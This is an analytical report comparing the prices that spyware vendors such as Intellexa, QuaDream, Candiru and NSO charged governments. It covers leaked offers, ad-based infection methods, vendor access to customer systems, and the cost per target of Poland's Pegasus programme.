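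The agency would have received a one-click browser attack that worked on both iPhones and Android phones. It could have divided its 20 slots between the two however it liked, without having to guess which phones its targets would carry.

The system was supposed to work on iOS 14.3, then Apple's latest version, and on versions up to 12 months old, as well as on Android 9 to 11. But the appendix of supported phones was narrower. It listed iPhones from the 7 to the 12 Pro Max, and its only Android phones were Samsung and Huawei models, none listed with a version newer than Android 10. Intellexa also limited its commitment to phones with Google's app store and services, which would have ruled out some of the Huawei models on the list, such as the P40. A buyer with one target could therefore have paid €13.6 million for a system that didn't work on that person's phone.

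Intellexa priced six extras:

| Option | Price | What the customer got |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance from the second year | 25% of the contract price per year | The same support as in the first year |
| Persistence | €2.4 million | An implant that survives a restart |
| Larger infection allowance | €900,000 | 100 more successful infections |
| Foreign numbers | €3.5 million | Use outside the customer's country |
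| Wi-Fi backpack | €950,000 | Zero-click infection from nearby, with portable equipment |
| SpearHead 360 | €4.5 million | A Wi-Fi interception system in a disguised vehicle |

A customer that bought one of everything on Intellexa's list would have paid €25.85 million in the first year, nearly twice the basic price. The company's founder, Tal Dilian, showed off a surveillance van to a Forbes reporter in Cyprus in 2019. The Cypriot authorities sought his arrest for illegal surveillance, and he settled the matter by paying a €1 million fine through his company.

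### From the price list to one person

The basic price works out at €680,000 per slot, or €34,000 per infection if the customer used all 400. Extra infections cost €9,000 each, about a quarter of that average, but were sold only in packages of 100. Only successful infections counted towards the allowance, so a target who ignored the link did not reduce it.

A government would have paid the full €13.6 million to target just one person's phone in its own country, and €17.1 million (about $20.2 million at the 2021 rate) to target one abroad. The offer did not exclude American numbers, which NSO barred its foreign customers from attacking. Vietnam's government, an Intellexa customer, tried to hack the devices of US officials, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026).

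At €17.1 million, the attack still required the target to open a link. Adding the backpack removed that requirement and brought the total to €18.05 million, but someone would have had to carry the backpack close to the target in a foreign country. A second year of maintenance would have cost another €3.4 million, or almost €4.3 million if Intellexa also charged the 25% on the option for foreign numbers.

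Whether persistence was worth buying depended on how many phones the customer wanted to follow. If all of them were iPhones that restarted once a week, eleven phones would need 572 infections a year, and the customer could cover the shortfall with two extra packages for €1.8 million. Twelve would need 624 infections and a third package, bringing the cost of the extra packages to €2.7 million, so persistence would be cheaper at €2.4 million.

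That calculation makes reinfection look better than it is, because with a one-click system the phone's owner has to open a new link each time, and few people would do that 52 times a year. But persistence was also limited. The implant did not survive a factory reset, and Intellexa warned that software updates might affect it. According to Gentile, Malhotra and Ventura of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, the implant could survive a restart only on iPhones in 2021, but Intellexa was offering the same for Android by April 2022.

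Intellexa asked Ukraine for about $804,000 per slot for Predator, more than NSO's standard European price for Pegasus. That price, from 2018 to 2020, was about $467,000 per slot and probably also bought one-click attacks within the customer's own country. Mazzetti and colleagues wrote that tools without zero-click technology were considerably cheaper, but the offer they published does not support this. The comparison is loose because NSO's figure is an executive's recollection and Intellexa might have lowered its price in negotiations.

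### The 2022 offer and the "$8 million exploit"

Someone posted screenshots of the other offer on a Russian-language hacker forum on 14 July 2022, and vx-underground, which collects malware code, shared them on Twitter on 24 August, according to Hackread's *European Spyware Vendor Offering Android and iOS Device Exploits*. The documents are undated but mention iOS 15.4.1, which Apple released in March 2022, so they can't be much older than the leak. SecNews, a Greek security site, linked the offer to Spain and possibly to its secret services, but this is unconfirmed.

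Intellexa wanted €8 million for ten slots and an allowance of 100 infections. The system was again one-click, worked on both iPhones and Android phones, and came with tools for analysing the stolen data and a 12-month warranty.

Many readers instead heard that the documents showed an $8 million zero-day exploit for iOS. vx-underground described them that way in its tweet, and Paganini's article repeated the claim in its headline, *Surveillance firm’s leaked docs show the purchase of an $8M iOS RCE*. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, which means running the attacker's code on a device remotely.) The article itself listed the ten slots, the 100 infections and the Android attacks, none of which would come with an iPhone exploit.

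SecurityWeek noted at the time that the customer would get an entire platform for the money. It also reported that brokers were then paying at most $2 million for a full zero-click chain, which makes $8 million an implausible price for a one-click attack on one type of phone. The customer could have used Intellexa's attacks for up to 100 successful infections, but would not have owned the exploit and could not have resold the code or built its own spyware around it.

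Gentile and colleagues instead attached the €8 million to Nova, which they called Intellexa's data-gathering module. Nova was probably not a separate module, because Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* lists it as one of the names Intellexa used to sell the whole Predator system. The offer also included an infection allowance, which a customer buying only analysis software would not have needed.

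### Were prices rising?

Gentile and colleagues concluded from the leaked offers that Intellexa's prices per infection were increasing every year. Between these two offers, the price per infection did more than double:

| | February 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic price | €13.6 million | €8 million |
| Concurrent slots | 20 | 10 |
| Infection allowance | 400 | 100 |
| Price per slot | €680,000 | €800,000 |
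| Price per infection | €34,000 | €80,000 |
| Price per day of monitoring, with every slot always full | about €1,860 | about €2,190 |

Most of that increase comes from the 2022 offer having ten infections per slot instead of the 20 in the 2021 offer. If a customer used its whole allowance and kept every slot full, an average infection could last about 36 days under the 2022 offer, up from about 18 under the 2021 one. The price of a day's monitoring rose by only about 18%.

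Even the 18% may reflect the size of the order, because fixed costs such as installation make smaller systems more expensive per slot. As a rough correction, removing 300 infections from the 2021 offer at the listed price of €9,000 each lowers its total to €10.9 million for 20 slots and 100 infections. That is €2.9 million more than the 2022 customer would have paid for ten slots. Intellexa's prices therefore rose if it would have taken more than €290,000 off the 2021 price for each slot removed, and fell if it would have taken off less. Intellexa listed no price for adding or removing a slot, so the two offers don't show whether its prices rose or fell.

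By July 2022, according to Gentile and colleagues, Intellexa had also added persistence to its Android system and supported Android versions up to 18 months old. If the €8 million price included persistence, it should be compared with the €16 million price of a 2021 system, which weakens the case that the price rose.

Someone at Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security bought Predator in 2020 for €5.6 million, according to SpaceWar's summary of reporting by Mediapart and Amnesty International. Without the number of infections, we can't calculate the price per infection. The three totals, €5.6 million, €13.6 million and €8 million, show no steady trend.

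### Two attempts to find what customers paid

Customs records hint at what Intellexa's customers paid after 2022. In *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, Vögele (2025) traced shipments from Pulse FZCO, a Dubai company that was probably a front for Intellexa. In October 2023, Pulse sent goods worth about $12.4 million to a Kazakh importer that had previously imported surveillance technology for the state. The paperwork described the goods in vague terms such as a "hardware-software complex" for data analysis.

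At the 2023 exchange rate, $12.4 million was about €11.5 million, which is between the two leaked offers. But it was probably not the price of a first system. Amnesty International has linked Kazakhstan to a Predator system that was already running in mid-2023, so the October shipment may have been an expansion or a replacement. Customs values can also leave out much of a deal. A shipment from the same company to the Philippines in September 2023 was worth only $113,532, far too little for a complete Predator system at either leaked price.

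For Greece, by contrast, ICIJ puts the number of prominent people targeted with Predator at 87, but the price is unknown. Dividing the prices in the two offers by 87 gives about €156,000 and €92,000 per person, but neither offer was made to the Greek customer, which may have paid a very different amount.

### Infection through advertisements

In December 2025 the news outlets Inside Story and Haaretz, working with the WAV Research Collective, published an investigation based on internal Intellexa documents, sales material and training videos. Amnesty International checked the technical evidence and was highly confident that the files were genuine. Its briefing contains no prices, but it helps explain what customers were paying for.

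Predator still relied almost entirely on one-click attacks. Intellexa had developed several ways to make a phone open the malicious link by itself, instead of building true zero-click exploits. The newest, Aladdin, used online advertising, as Candiru's spyware has. The operator paid to show the target a malicious advert on an ordinary website or in an app, and according to Intellexa's own material, the target only had to see it.

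The hard part was making sure that the right person saw the advert. Intellexa designed Aladdin to pick out the target by their phone's public IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. A government can ask its own mobile operators for the IP address of someone in the country, but usually not for that of someone abroad. So although Aladdin could in principle infect a phone anywhere in the world, a customer that had paid €3.5 million for foreign numbers would still have needed another way to find the target online. The attacker also had to outbid ordinary advertisers for the space.

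It is unclear how fully Aladdin was developed and whether it was ever used. In July 2022 a company linked to Intellexa's network received an invoice for a proof of concept called "Aladin". Amnesty International believes that working Predator systems supported the method in 2024, while Vögele knew of no reports of its use against a real target. They could both be right, since a system can include a feature that no customer has used. Vögele also described test adverts, such as fake job offers, that infected people who interacted with them. That would make the early version closer to a one-click attack.

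Aladdin still needed a working browser exploit, but Intellexa has been good at replacing exploits that phone makers disable. It was responsible for at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits that Google's researchers had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*.

### What Intellexa's staff could see

Intellexa wrote its offers so that it could claim to know little about what its customers did. The customer was responsible for the domains and relay servers, and Intellexa delivered the hardware only as far as a freight terminal or airport. Gentile and colleagues argue that these terms let the company deny knowing who the targets were or where the equipment ended up.

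The arrangement also left the customer with most of the risk of exposure. When researchers publish a list of malicious domains, those domains belong to one customer, and Intellexa can keep supplying its other customers.

Each licence covered phone numbers with a single country code, and customers paid extra to cover others. Intellexa therefore could not plausibly deny knowing that any government buying the €3.5 million option planned to spy on foreign numbers.

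A leaked training video from mid-2023 suggests that the company could see much more. In it, an Intellexa instructor enters a customer's system using TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial remote-control program. The TeamViewer window shows at least ten customers under code names such as Eagle, Falcon and Rhino. The instructor browses the customer's logs for about half an hour. The logs record a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the malicious link, the target's IP address and the phone's software version.

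Another window on the same computer shows a login page for what Amnesty International concluded was the customer's Predator dashboard, where operators add targets and read stolen data. The username is already filled in. The instructor does not log in during the video, so the footage shows that staff could reach the dashboard but does not establish that they read the data inside. Amnesty International cautioned that Intellexa may not have had this access to every customer, or at all times.

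Vendors need some access to repair faults. One supplier of such systems said his customers allow TeamViewer connections only for as long as necessary and under their supervision, according to *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims*. Nothing in the video indicates that the customer had approved the connection. When a trainee asked whether this was a test system, the instructor said it was live.

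Haaretz put the findings to Intellexa on 26 November 2025 and asked whether customers had approved the access and whether there were any technical limits on it. A lawyer for Dilian replied on 3 December that his client had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". The lawyer did not answer the specific questions.

### What secrecy from the vendor is worth

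The 2021 offer had no option for a system that Intellexa's staff could not enter, so secrecy from the vendor has no list price. A rough measure of its value is the maintenance a customer would lose by cutting the vendor's connection. Maintenance of the basic system cost €3.4 million a year, so a government willing to give up all of it to keep Intellexa out must value its secrecy at that much or more. A customer that let staff in only under supervision would lose much less.

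The value also depends on the target. A police force investigating drug dealers with a judge's approval may not care much if a technician in Athens sees an IP address. A government spying on its own opposition, or on an employee of a foreign company, has more to fear. It has to trust the vendor's staff and rely on the vendor to protect its own files, which Intellexa evidently failed to do.

A government also has to worry about what the vendor might reveal in court. Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist whose phone had been infected with Predator, waited almost five years for a ruling, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). On 26 February 2026, a Greek court convicted Dilian and three others of illegally accessing information systems and breaching the secrecy of communications. One of the three owned the Greek security firm that had bought Predator. The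 court sentenced each defendant to eight years in prison, suspended while they appeal. Dilian told ICIJ that the verdict was "fundamentally irreconcilable with the evidentiary record" and that he refused to be a scapegoat.

The Greek government has always denied owning Predator. But To Vima reported that after the conviction, Dilian's representatives cited a 2020 document that they described as a cooperation agreement with Greece's National Intelligence Service on the use of the spyware. Dilian has an obvious interest in shifting the blame to the state. Any government that buys from a vendor risks the vendor someday having a reason to blame it too.

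## Candiru's and QuaDream's offers

Intellexa limited both how many phones a Predator customer could watch at once and how many it could infect in total. QuaDream and Candiru, two other Israeli vendors, seem to have set only one limit each. QuaDream sold a fixed number of break-ins a year, while Candiru allowed unlimited attacks but capped how many devices a customer could monitor at once.

### QuaDream's 50 break-ins a year

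Bing and Satter of Reuters reviewed two brochures, from 2019 and 2020, for QuaDream's phone spyware, Reign. The 2019 brochure offered a system that could launch 50 smartphone break-ins a year for $2.2 million, excluding maintenance. A customer that used all 50 would have paid $44,000 for each.

Two people familiar with Reign's sales told the reporters that the price was typically higher than the brochure's $2.2 million, so that figure is better read as the low end. Priezkalns wrote in *Second Israeli Spyware Business Exploited iPhone Zero-Click Vulnerabilities* that Reign sold for a similar price to Pegasus. The brochure doesn't support that, since its price is less than a third of NSO's standard European price of $7 million.

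It is also unclear what the $2.2 million covered. One brochure listed live call recording and control of the cameras and microphone under a "Premium Collection", which suggests that QuaDream also sold a cheaper version without them. According to a sales deck described in Haaretz's *Secretive Israeli cyber firm selling spy-tech to Saudi Arabia*, Reign could infect iPhones with zero-click attacks. The Citizen Lab's *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023) later reported traces of a suspected zero-click attack from 2021, which appears to have used calendar invitations that the phone accepted without notifying its owner. These traces are good evidence of what Reign could do in 2021, but they don't show that a customer got the same capability for $2.2 million in 2019.

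QuaDream sold Reign abroad through InReach, a company in Cyprus. Under their agreement, InReach kept 8% of the revenue, or $176,000 on a $2.2 million sale. That margin is small compared with Tech Bull's mark-up, if the Mexican authorities were right about it.

In May 2020 QuaDream asked a Cypriot court to freeze InReach's assets, saying InReach owed it $6,079,814. The Citizen Lab presumes this was QuaDream's 92% share of sales since a June 2019 invoice. If so, those sales came to about $6.6 million, almost exactly the brochure price of three systems. But the money could have come from a single, more expensive system, or from instalments and maintenance fees, so the match may be a coincidence.

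### Candiru's 16 million euros

Candiru, founded in 2014, is best known for spyware that infects Windows computers. In 2020 the Israeli newspaper TheMarker published a leaked proposal from Candiru to one of its customers. Under the main terms, which Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Hooking Candiru*, the customer would pay €16 million for unlimited infection attempts and could monitor ten devices at once. That is €1.6 million per simultaneously monitored device, twice what Intellexa asked in 2022.

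The customer could then add to the basic system:

| Item | Price | What the customer got |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system | €16 million | 10 slots and unlimited attempts |
| Smaller expansion | €1.5 million | 15 more slots and one more country |
| Larger expansion | €5.5 million | 25 more slots and five more countries |
| Remote shell | €1.5 million | The ability to run any command on the target's computer |
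| Sherlock | €6 million | Another way to infect Windows computers, iPhones and Android phones |

Capturing messages from some apps, including Signal, also cost extra. The remote shell worried Marczak and colleagues because an operator could use it to plant incriminating files.

Extra slots cost far less than those in the basic system. Even if the additional country in the smaller expansion was worth nothing, each extra slot cost €100,000, a sixteenth of the basic system's price per slot. If Candiru charged the same for every extra slot and the same for every extra country, the only prices that fit both expansions are €40,000 per slot and €900,000 per country. Candiru may not have priced them that way, but €900,000 was about $1 million in 2019, at the bottom of the range that NSO's witness recalled for use abroad.

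The €16 million may not have bought access to phones. Benjakob, who investigated Sherlock for Haaretz, says Candiru's 2019 proposal offered Sherlock alongside spyware for PCs. Marczak and colleagues list other ways to get into a device, including malicious links, interception of the target's internet traffic and physical access, but Sherlock is the only one they associate with iPhones and Android phones. A customer that needed Sherlock to reach a phone would have paid €22 million, or about $24.6 million at the 2019 rate.

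Sherlock came from another Israeli company, Insanet, and infected devices through online adverts. An article in Scientific American put its price at $6.4 million for a single infection. This is probably a misreading of Benjakob, who wrote that using Sherlock for an infection would cost the client an extra €6 million. The proposal allowed unlimited attempts, so €6 million makes more sense as a one-off charge for adding Sherlock to the system. Benjakob converted it to $6.7 million, which fits the 2019 exchange rate. The article's $6.4 million fits the rate in 2023, when the investigation appeared.

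Few customers can have paid Candiru €16 million for a basic system in a single year. Recorded Future (2025), citing court filings, put the company's 2018 revenue at $20 million to $30 million. One sale at that price ($17.9 million at the 2019 exchange rate) would have brought in at least 60% of that revenue, yet Candiru had government clients in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America. Most of them must have bought less, negotiated a lower price or paid over several years.

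Israeli media reported in April 2025 that the American firm Integrity Partners had bought Candiru for $30 million, according to *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than Candiru's asking price for two basic systems in 2019, but the US government had blacklisted the company in 2021, which would have lowered its value. Candiru now operates as Integrity Labs.

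### One person for a year, or fifty for a week

These sums compare a government that wants to watch one person for a year with one that wants to watch fifty people for a week each. They assume a one-year contract, because the published descriptions of Candiru's proposal don't give the contract's length. They leave out maintenance and any charge for use abroad.

| | QuaDream | Candiru, basic system | Candiru with Sherlock |
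|---|---|---|---|
| Entry price | $2.2 million | €16 million ($17.9 million) | €22 million ($24.6 million) |
| Average cost, one person for a year | $2.2 million | €16 million ($17.9 million) | €22 million ($24.6 million) |
| Average cost, fifty people for a week each | $44,000 | €320,000 ($358,000) | €440,000 ($493,000) |

QuaDream is far cheaper for both buyers, even if its real price was two or three times what the brochure said.

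A buyer with one target might still need the other 49 break-ins. If Reign did not survive a restart and the target restarted the phone every week, monitoring that person for a year would take 52 break-ins, two more than the allowance of 50. Candiru's customer could reinfect the same device as often as necessary without paying more.

The buyer with fifty targets would use QuaDream's whole allowance, leaving nothing for failed attempts. Reuters wrote that a customer could "launch" break-ins, which leaves open whether failed attempts counted. If they did, and half the attempts failed, the customer would reach only 25 people, at $88,000 each. Under Candiru's terms a failed attempt cost nothing extra, so the customer could keep sending links to someone who ignored the first few. Being careful about links would still have protected that person.

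Candiru's customer could watch all fifty people in five weeks, ten at a time, leaving the system free for the other 47 weeks of the year. It would need both expansions only if it wanted to watch all fifty in the same week, for example during an election. They would bring the total to 50 slots and the price to €23 million, or €460,000 per person. Reuters mentioned no limit on how many phones a QuaDream customer could watch at once, but the full offer may have contained one.

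Candiru becomes cheaper than QuaDream for a customer with a much longer list of targets. Its ten slots, in constant use, could cover 520 people for a week each, at about €30,800 ($34,400) per person. If QuaDream sold further break-ins at $44,000 each, Candiru's basic system would cost less per person above about 407 targets a year, a number that allows about nine days for each. Adding Sherlock raises the threshold to about 560 targets and cuts the time to six and a half days. Candiru's terms therefore suited an agency that wanted a brief look at hundreds of devices, perhaps to copy what was already on them.

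### Forbidden countries and actual victims

Under Candiru's proposal, the product would work in "all agreed upon territories" but not in certain countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran. NSO had mentioned the same list, according to Marczak and colleagues.

Microsoft, which investigated Candiru with them, found at least 100 victims. They were in Palestine, Israel, Iran, Lebanon, Yemen, Spain, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Armenia and Singapore. Two of those places were on the forbidden list. The researchers also found at least 764 web domains that they linked to Candiru and its customers, many imitating real organisations, and some of these suggest an interest in other forbidden countries:

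| Forbidden country | Victims found by Microsoft | Other signs of interest |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None reported | A domain imitating Black Lives Matter |
| Russia | None reported | A domain imitating the Russian postal service |
| China | None reported | None reported |
| Israel | Yes | None reported |
| Iran | Yes | A domain imitating the Tehran Times |

A fake website is much weaker evidence than an infected computer. People outside the United States follow Black Lives Matter too, and a domain doesn't show that anyone visited it.

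The victims in Israel and Iran show that the list was not a technical barrier built into every system Candiru sold. They don't prove that a customer broke its contract, because the list comes from one proposal and Candiru may have given other customers different terms. Marczak and colleagues believed that someone was operating a Candiru system from Israel, and an Israeli agency would have had obvious reasons to want access in both countries. NSO says it blocks American numbers in the versions it sells to foreign customers, but nothing comparable has come out about Candiru. An American would therefore be relying mainly on a clause in Candiru's contract with a foreign government.

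Most of the places on Microsoft's list, including Spain, are ones the proposal did not rule out. In their investigation of spyware attacks on Catalans, Scott-Railton, Campo and colleagues (2022) identified four people targeted with Candiru's spyware.

QuaDream's victims were also widely spread. The Citizen Lab identified five, including one in an unnamed North American country. That person's phone showed traces of Reign in 2021 while running the latest version of Apple's software, so keeping it up to date had not protected it.

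### Candiru's spyware and Discover-Tech's adverts

Candiru's customers could later also reach people through adverts. *Exposing AdFection*, the Citizen Lab's October 2026 report on Discover-Tech and Al Jazeera, was the first public confirmation that targeted adverts had delivered a commercial vendor's zero-click spyware.

The attacks took place in 2024 and 2025. Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reports that the adverts had infected devices used by at least 45 journalists, but EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) notes that 45 is the number of devices targeted, not the number confirmed infected. Starks reports that the Citizen Lab could not say which customer was responsible.

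Discover-Tech's platform, Controlium, let clients target one person by advertising ID, browser cookie or IP address, according to *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (Kaňuchová, 2026). An advertising ID is a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. When an advert appeared on a screen, it contacted Discover-Tech's server, which checked whether the viewer was a target. Most viewers got an empty response, and the companies that carried the advert never handled the malicious code.

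The direct evidence is stronger for computers than for phones. Rijo explains that Al Jazeera's network logs repeatedly showed a device contacting Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that vetted it, then a Candiru server that controlled the spyware. The piece of spyware that the researchers recovered from one of the devices was a Windows file. Discover-Tech placed adverts in about 75,000 mobile apps, so it could show them to phone users, but this doesn't establish that Candiru had a working exploit for those phones.

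Controlium may also have made it easier to find a target abroad. Intellexa's Aladdin relied on the target's IP address, which a government can rarely get from a foreign mobile operator. An advertising ID stays the same when the phone crosses a border, but the attacker has to find out whose it is. Starks describes a separate group, which the researchers call DARK CARTOGRAPHER, that used Discover-Tech's infrastructure to match advertising IDs to phone numbers on a large scale. A spyware customer with access to those matches could start with only a phone number, but there is no public evidence that Candiru's customers had that access.

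Smalley reports that the advertising security firm Confiant found evidence that Discover-Tech's adverts had also appeared on US Department of Defense networks. The US is on Candiru's list of forbidden countries. The researchers did not say that any device there was infected, and the adverts may have only collected information about the people who saw them.

No price for Discover-Tech's service is public. Smalley reports that Candiru had a contract to use the platform, but nobody has reported what Candiru charged its own customers for the method. The nearest figure is the €6 million for Sherlock, but that was Insanet's product, and the proposal dates from 2019, before Discover-Tech was registered in March 2020.

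The advertising space was probably a small part of the cost. Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech bid on about 3.77 billion advert slots and won roughly 442 million, according to Kaňuchová. Each dollar in the average price per thousand adverts would have added about $442,000 to its spending for all clients over those four months. Reaching one chosen person takes a tiny fraction of those adverts. The expensive parts are the exploit and a trusted place in the advertising market. Discover-Tech lost much of its trusted place in October 2026, when Google and the trade body IAB Europe removed it from their lists of approved vendors.

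## What Poland, Ghana and the United States paid

The leaked offers give only prices, but for Poland the number of people spied on is public too. The country's Central Anticorruption Bureau bought Pegasus in 2017, when the Law and Justice party was in government. After the party lost power, the new prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that the security services had used the system against 578 people between 2017 and 2022.

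The bureau reportedly paid 33.4 million zloty, or about $8.8 million at the 2017 rate. That averages about 58,000 zloty ($15,300) for each of the 578 people, less than a quarter of the $64,000 per infection in the Mexican attorney general's contract. But sources disagree about what the 33.4 million zloty covered, and it may not have covered all 578 people.

### Where the 25 million zloty went

The bureau bought Pegasus through a Polish reseller, Matic. According to Fortuna, in *Poland investigates use and misuse of Pegasus*, Matic bought the system from NSO for 25 million zloty and sold it to the bureau for 33.4 million. That would be a mark-up of 8.4 million, about a third of NSO's price.

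Both sums are real, but the purchase documents suggest a different explanation. In September 2017 the bureau's head, Ernest Bejda, asked the justice minister for 25 million zloty from the Justice Fund, which exists mainly to help victims of crime. According to declassified documents described in TVP Info's *Bodnar*, the fund sent 13.36 million to a special account on 9 October, and the bureau passed it on to Matic three days later. Another 11.64 million followed in November and also went to Matic. Krzysztof Kwiatkowski, who ran Poland's Supreme Audit Office at the time, gave a parliamentary inquiry the same two amounts, according to TVP World's *Pegasus*.

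The two payments add up to exactly 25 million, so the documented 25 million is what Matic received from the fund, not what it paid NSO.

The Supreme Audit Office found in 2018 that the bureau had spent the 33.4 million on a surveillance system. Most of the money came from the Justice Fund, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish state auditor has invoice showing purchase of spyware used against opposition* (2022). The 25 million is three-quarters of that total, so it is almost certainly part of it rather than a separate, earlier price.

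That leaves 8.4 million zloty to explain. In TVN24's *Poland's state auditor reveals invoices for purchase of special technology*, the reporter Piotr Świerczek said that roughly 10 million more had been spent on putting the system into operation, and that the papers on this spending were classified. His figure could be 8.4 million rounded up. But the original 25 million may also have covered some of this work. The Polish Senate's *Raport końcowy z prac Komisji Nadzwyczajnej do spraw wyjaśnienia przypadków nielegalnej inwigilacji* (2023) cites a document on the 25 million that lists equipment, software, start-up and training as delivered.

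The public knows about the 25 million only because it came from the Justice Fund. Auditors checking the fund noticed the transfer and judged it unlawful, because Polish law allows the bureau to draw money only from the state budget. If the bureau had paid for everything itself, those invoices might have stayed secret like the rest. Politicians from the former government defended the payment, saying the fund had a duty to finance the fight against crime.

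Bejda gave the minister a third total, about 40 million zloty for the whole project, which is 6.6 million more than the auditors found. He made that estimate before the bureau signed its contract with Matic on 3 October, so the auditors' figure is better evidence of what the bureau spent. But the plan included a third instalment, due after final acceptance of the system, and the first two had used up the fund's 25 million. If the bureau paid the third from its own budget, that payment could account for some or all of the missing 8.4 million between the fund's money and the auditors' total.

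### What Matic may have kept

Matic's mark-up is unknown because no public document gives the price it paid NSO. Fortuna's version could still be right, but only if NSO happened to charge Matic the same round sum that the Justice Fund gave the bureau. More likely, someone mistook the fund's contribution for NSO's price.

A Hungarian purchase makes the coincidence a little more plausible. Sources told the investigative outlet VSquare that Hungary's Pegasus system cost about €6 million net. Hungary also used an intermediary, which bought the system from an NSO company in Luxembourg. At 2017 exchange rates, 25 million zloty was about €5.9 million, or $6.6 million, slightly below the $7 million that NSO's witness remembered as the standard European price from 2018 to 2020. NSO may well have charged Matic a similar amount, but the number of phones each system covered could have changed the price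 by millions.

The 25 million may also have included tax, since the audit office described Matic's two bills as VAT invoices. If it included Poland's 23% VAT, about 4.7 million was tax, leaving 20.3 million for Matic and NSO to share.

Even if the mark-up were known, not all of it would be profit. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* explains that resellers often add technical support, training and local adaptation to the product. Matic may have done some of the installation itself, in which case part of its margin paid for work that another customer would have bought from NSO.

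### How the average fell

TVN24's *Prosecutor General* (2024) gives the prosecutor general's count of people targeted each year. The last column below shows the 33.4 million zloty divided by the total number of people targeted up to that point, excluding any later payments.

| Year | People targeted | Total so far | Average cost per person so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 6 | about 5.6 million zloty |
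| 2018 | 100 | 106 | about 315,000 zloty |
| 2019 | 140 | 246 | about 136,000 zloty |
| 2020 | 161 | 407 | about 82,000 zloty |
| 2021 | 162 | 569 | about 59,000 zloty |
| 2022 | 9 | 578 | about 58,000 zloty |

If the 33.4 million zloty covered only the first year of service, the most suitable average is the one for the end of 2018, about 315,000 zloty ($83,000). The average of 58,000 zloty would be right only if the bureau never paid for Pegasus again.

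That is unlikely. In its 2016 price list, NSO charged 17% of the total price for maintenance in each year after the first. On those terms, four more years of maintenance would have cost the bureau 22.7 million zloty, raising the total to 56.1 million and the average to about 97,000 zloty per person. The bureau may have negotiated different terms, or bought more capacity as the number of targets grew.

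The public can't check this, because the bureau is allowed to keep its running costs secret. The bureau refused an association's request for the total cost of buying and using Pegasus, the number of times it had used the system and the names of the people it had targeted. In *II SA/Wa 1052/25* (2025), Warsaw's administrative court (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie) overturned the refusal to disclose the purchase cost, partly because the justice ministry had already published papers about it. But the court let the bureau withhold the cost of using Pegasus and the number of uses, reasoning that they would reveal the bureau's technical capabilities. Publishing the purchase cost could settle whether the bureau paid 33.4 or 40 million zloty, but it would not reveal Matic's mark-up, since Matic billed the bureau.

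### Three agencies and one known bill

The anti-corruption bureau spent the 33.4 million zloty, but it targeted only some of the 578 people. The Internal Security Agency and the Military Counterintelligence Service also used Pegasus, according to The Independent's *Poland's prosecutor general says previous government used spyware against hundreds of people* (2024). The published count doesn't show how many people each agency targeted.

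Dividing the price of the bureau's system by all 578 people makes sense if the other two agencies used that system. If they bought their own, the calculation divides one agency's spending by three agencies' targets. If the bureau accounted for half of the 578, for example, it would have spent an average of about 116,000 zloty per person, before maintenance.

In February 2026, prosecutors charged the former heads of the other two agencies with allowing the use of Pegasus while knowing that it lacked the required security accreditation (Notes from Poland, *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware*, 2026). Both deny wrongdoing. The charges concern permission to use Pegasus, so they don't show who paid for it.

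The count may include some people twice, because the yearly figures add up to exactly 578 and some people were under surveillance in more than one year. Andrzej Długosz, who ran a public relations agency, was a target from March 2018, and operators had spied on his phone 61 times by November 2019, according to the European Parliament's *Mission report following the delegation to Warsaw, Poland* (2022). The prosecutor general counted him either in one of those years or in both. If one person in five was counted in two years, there were about 480 different people, at an average of about 69,000 zloty each.

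There is less doubt that the count refers to Pegasus. Bodnar's document mentioned only "operational surveillance" of end devices, but his spokeswoman confirmed that this meant Pegasus, as Notes from Poland (2024) reported.

The fall to nine people in 2022 fits the account of Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister in charge of the security services, who said Poland lost its licence because it had used Pegasus without justification. A customer that loses its licence early gets less for its money, although nobody has said whether NSO refunded any of it. General Piotr Pytel, a former head of military counterintelligence, told a European Parliament delegation in September 2022 that the Polish services were probably still using Pegasus, something similar, or both. If they had switched to another vendor's product, these figures would not include its price or its targets.

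### One politician, 33 infections

An average per person also doesn't show how much each person was surveilled. In 2019 the politician Krzysztof Brejza was running the election campaign of Poland's largest opposition group. Operators broke into his phone 33 times between 26 April and 23 October, about once every five and a half days. The Senate's report matches some of the break-ins to campaign events, including the day the opposition presented its candidates and the day he registered to stand.

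The lawyer Roman Giertych's phone was broken into at least 18 times. Including Długosz's 61 break-ins, the total for three people is at least 112. These three are probably not typical, because researchers looked closely at the phones of prominent government critics. But if the 578 people averaged even ten infections each, the 33.4 million zloty would come to about 5,800 zloty ($1,500) per infection.

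Such a low figure would be a poor guide to what another vendor would charge. Under Intellexa's 2021 offer, 33 infections would have used about a twelfth of the customer's allowance, worth €1.1 million at the offer's average price. How expensive a target Brejza was for the bureau depends on whether its contract counted people, phones watched at once, or infections.

The closest estimate of the cost per target relies on a former Matic employee, whom the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza quoted anonymously. According to Ciobanu's *Pegasus Spyware Scandal Escalates, Raising Pressure On Polish Government*, the source said that the first contract included 40 licences, enough to put 40 people under surveillance. The contract cost 33.4 million zloty, or 835,000 zloty (about $221,000) per licence. That is less than half of NSO's standard European price per concurrent slot.

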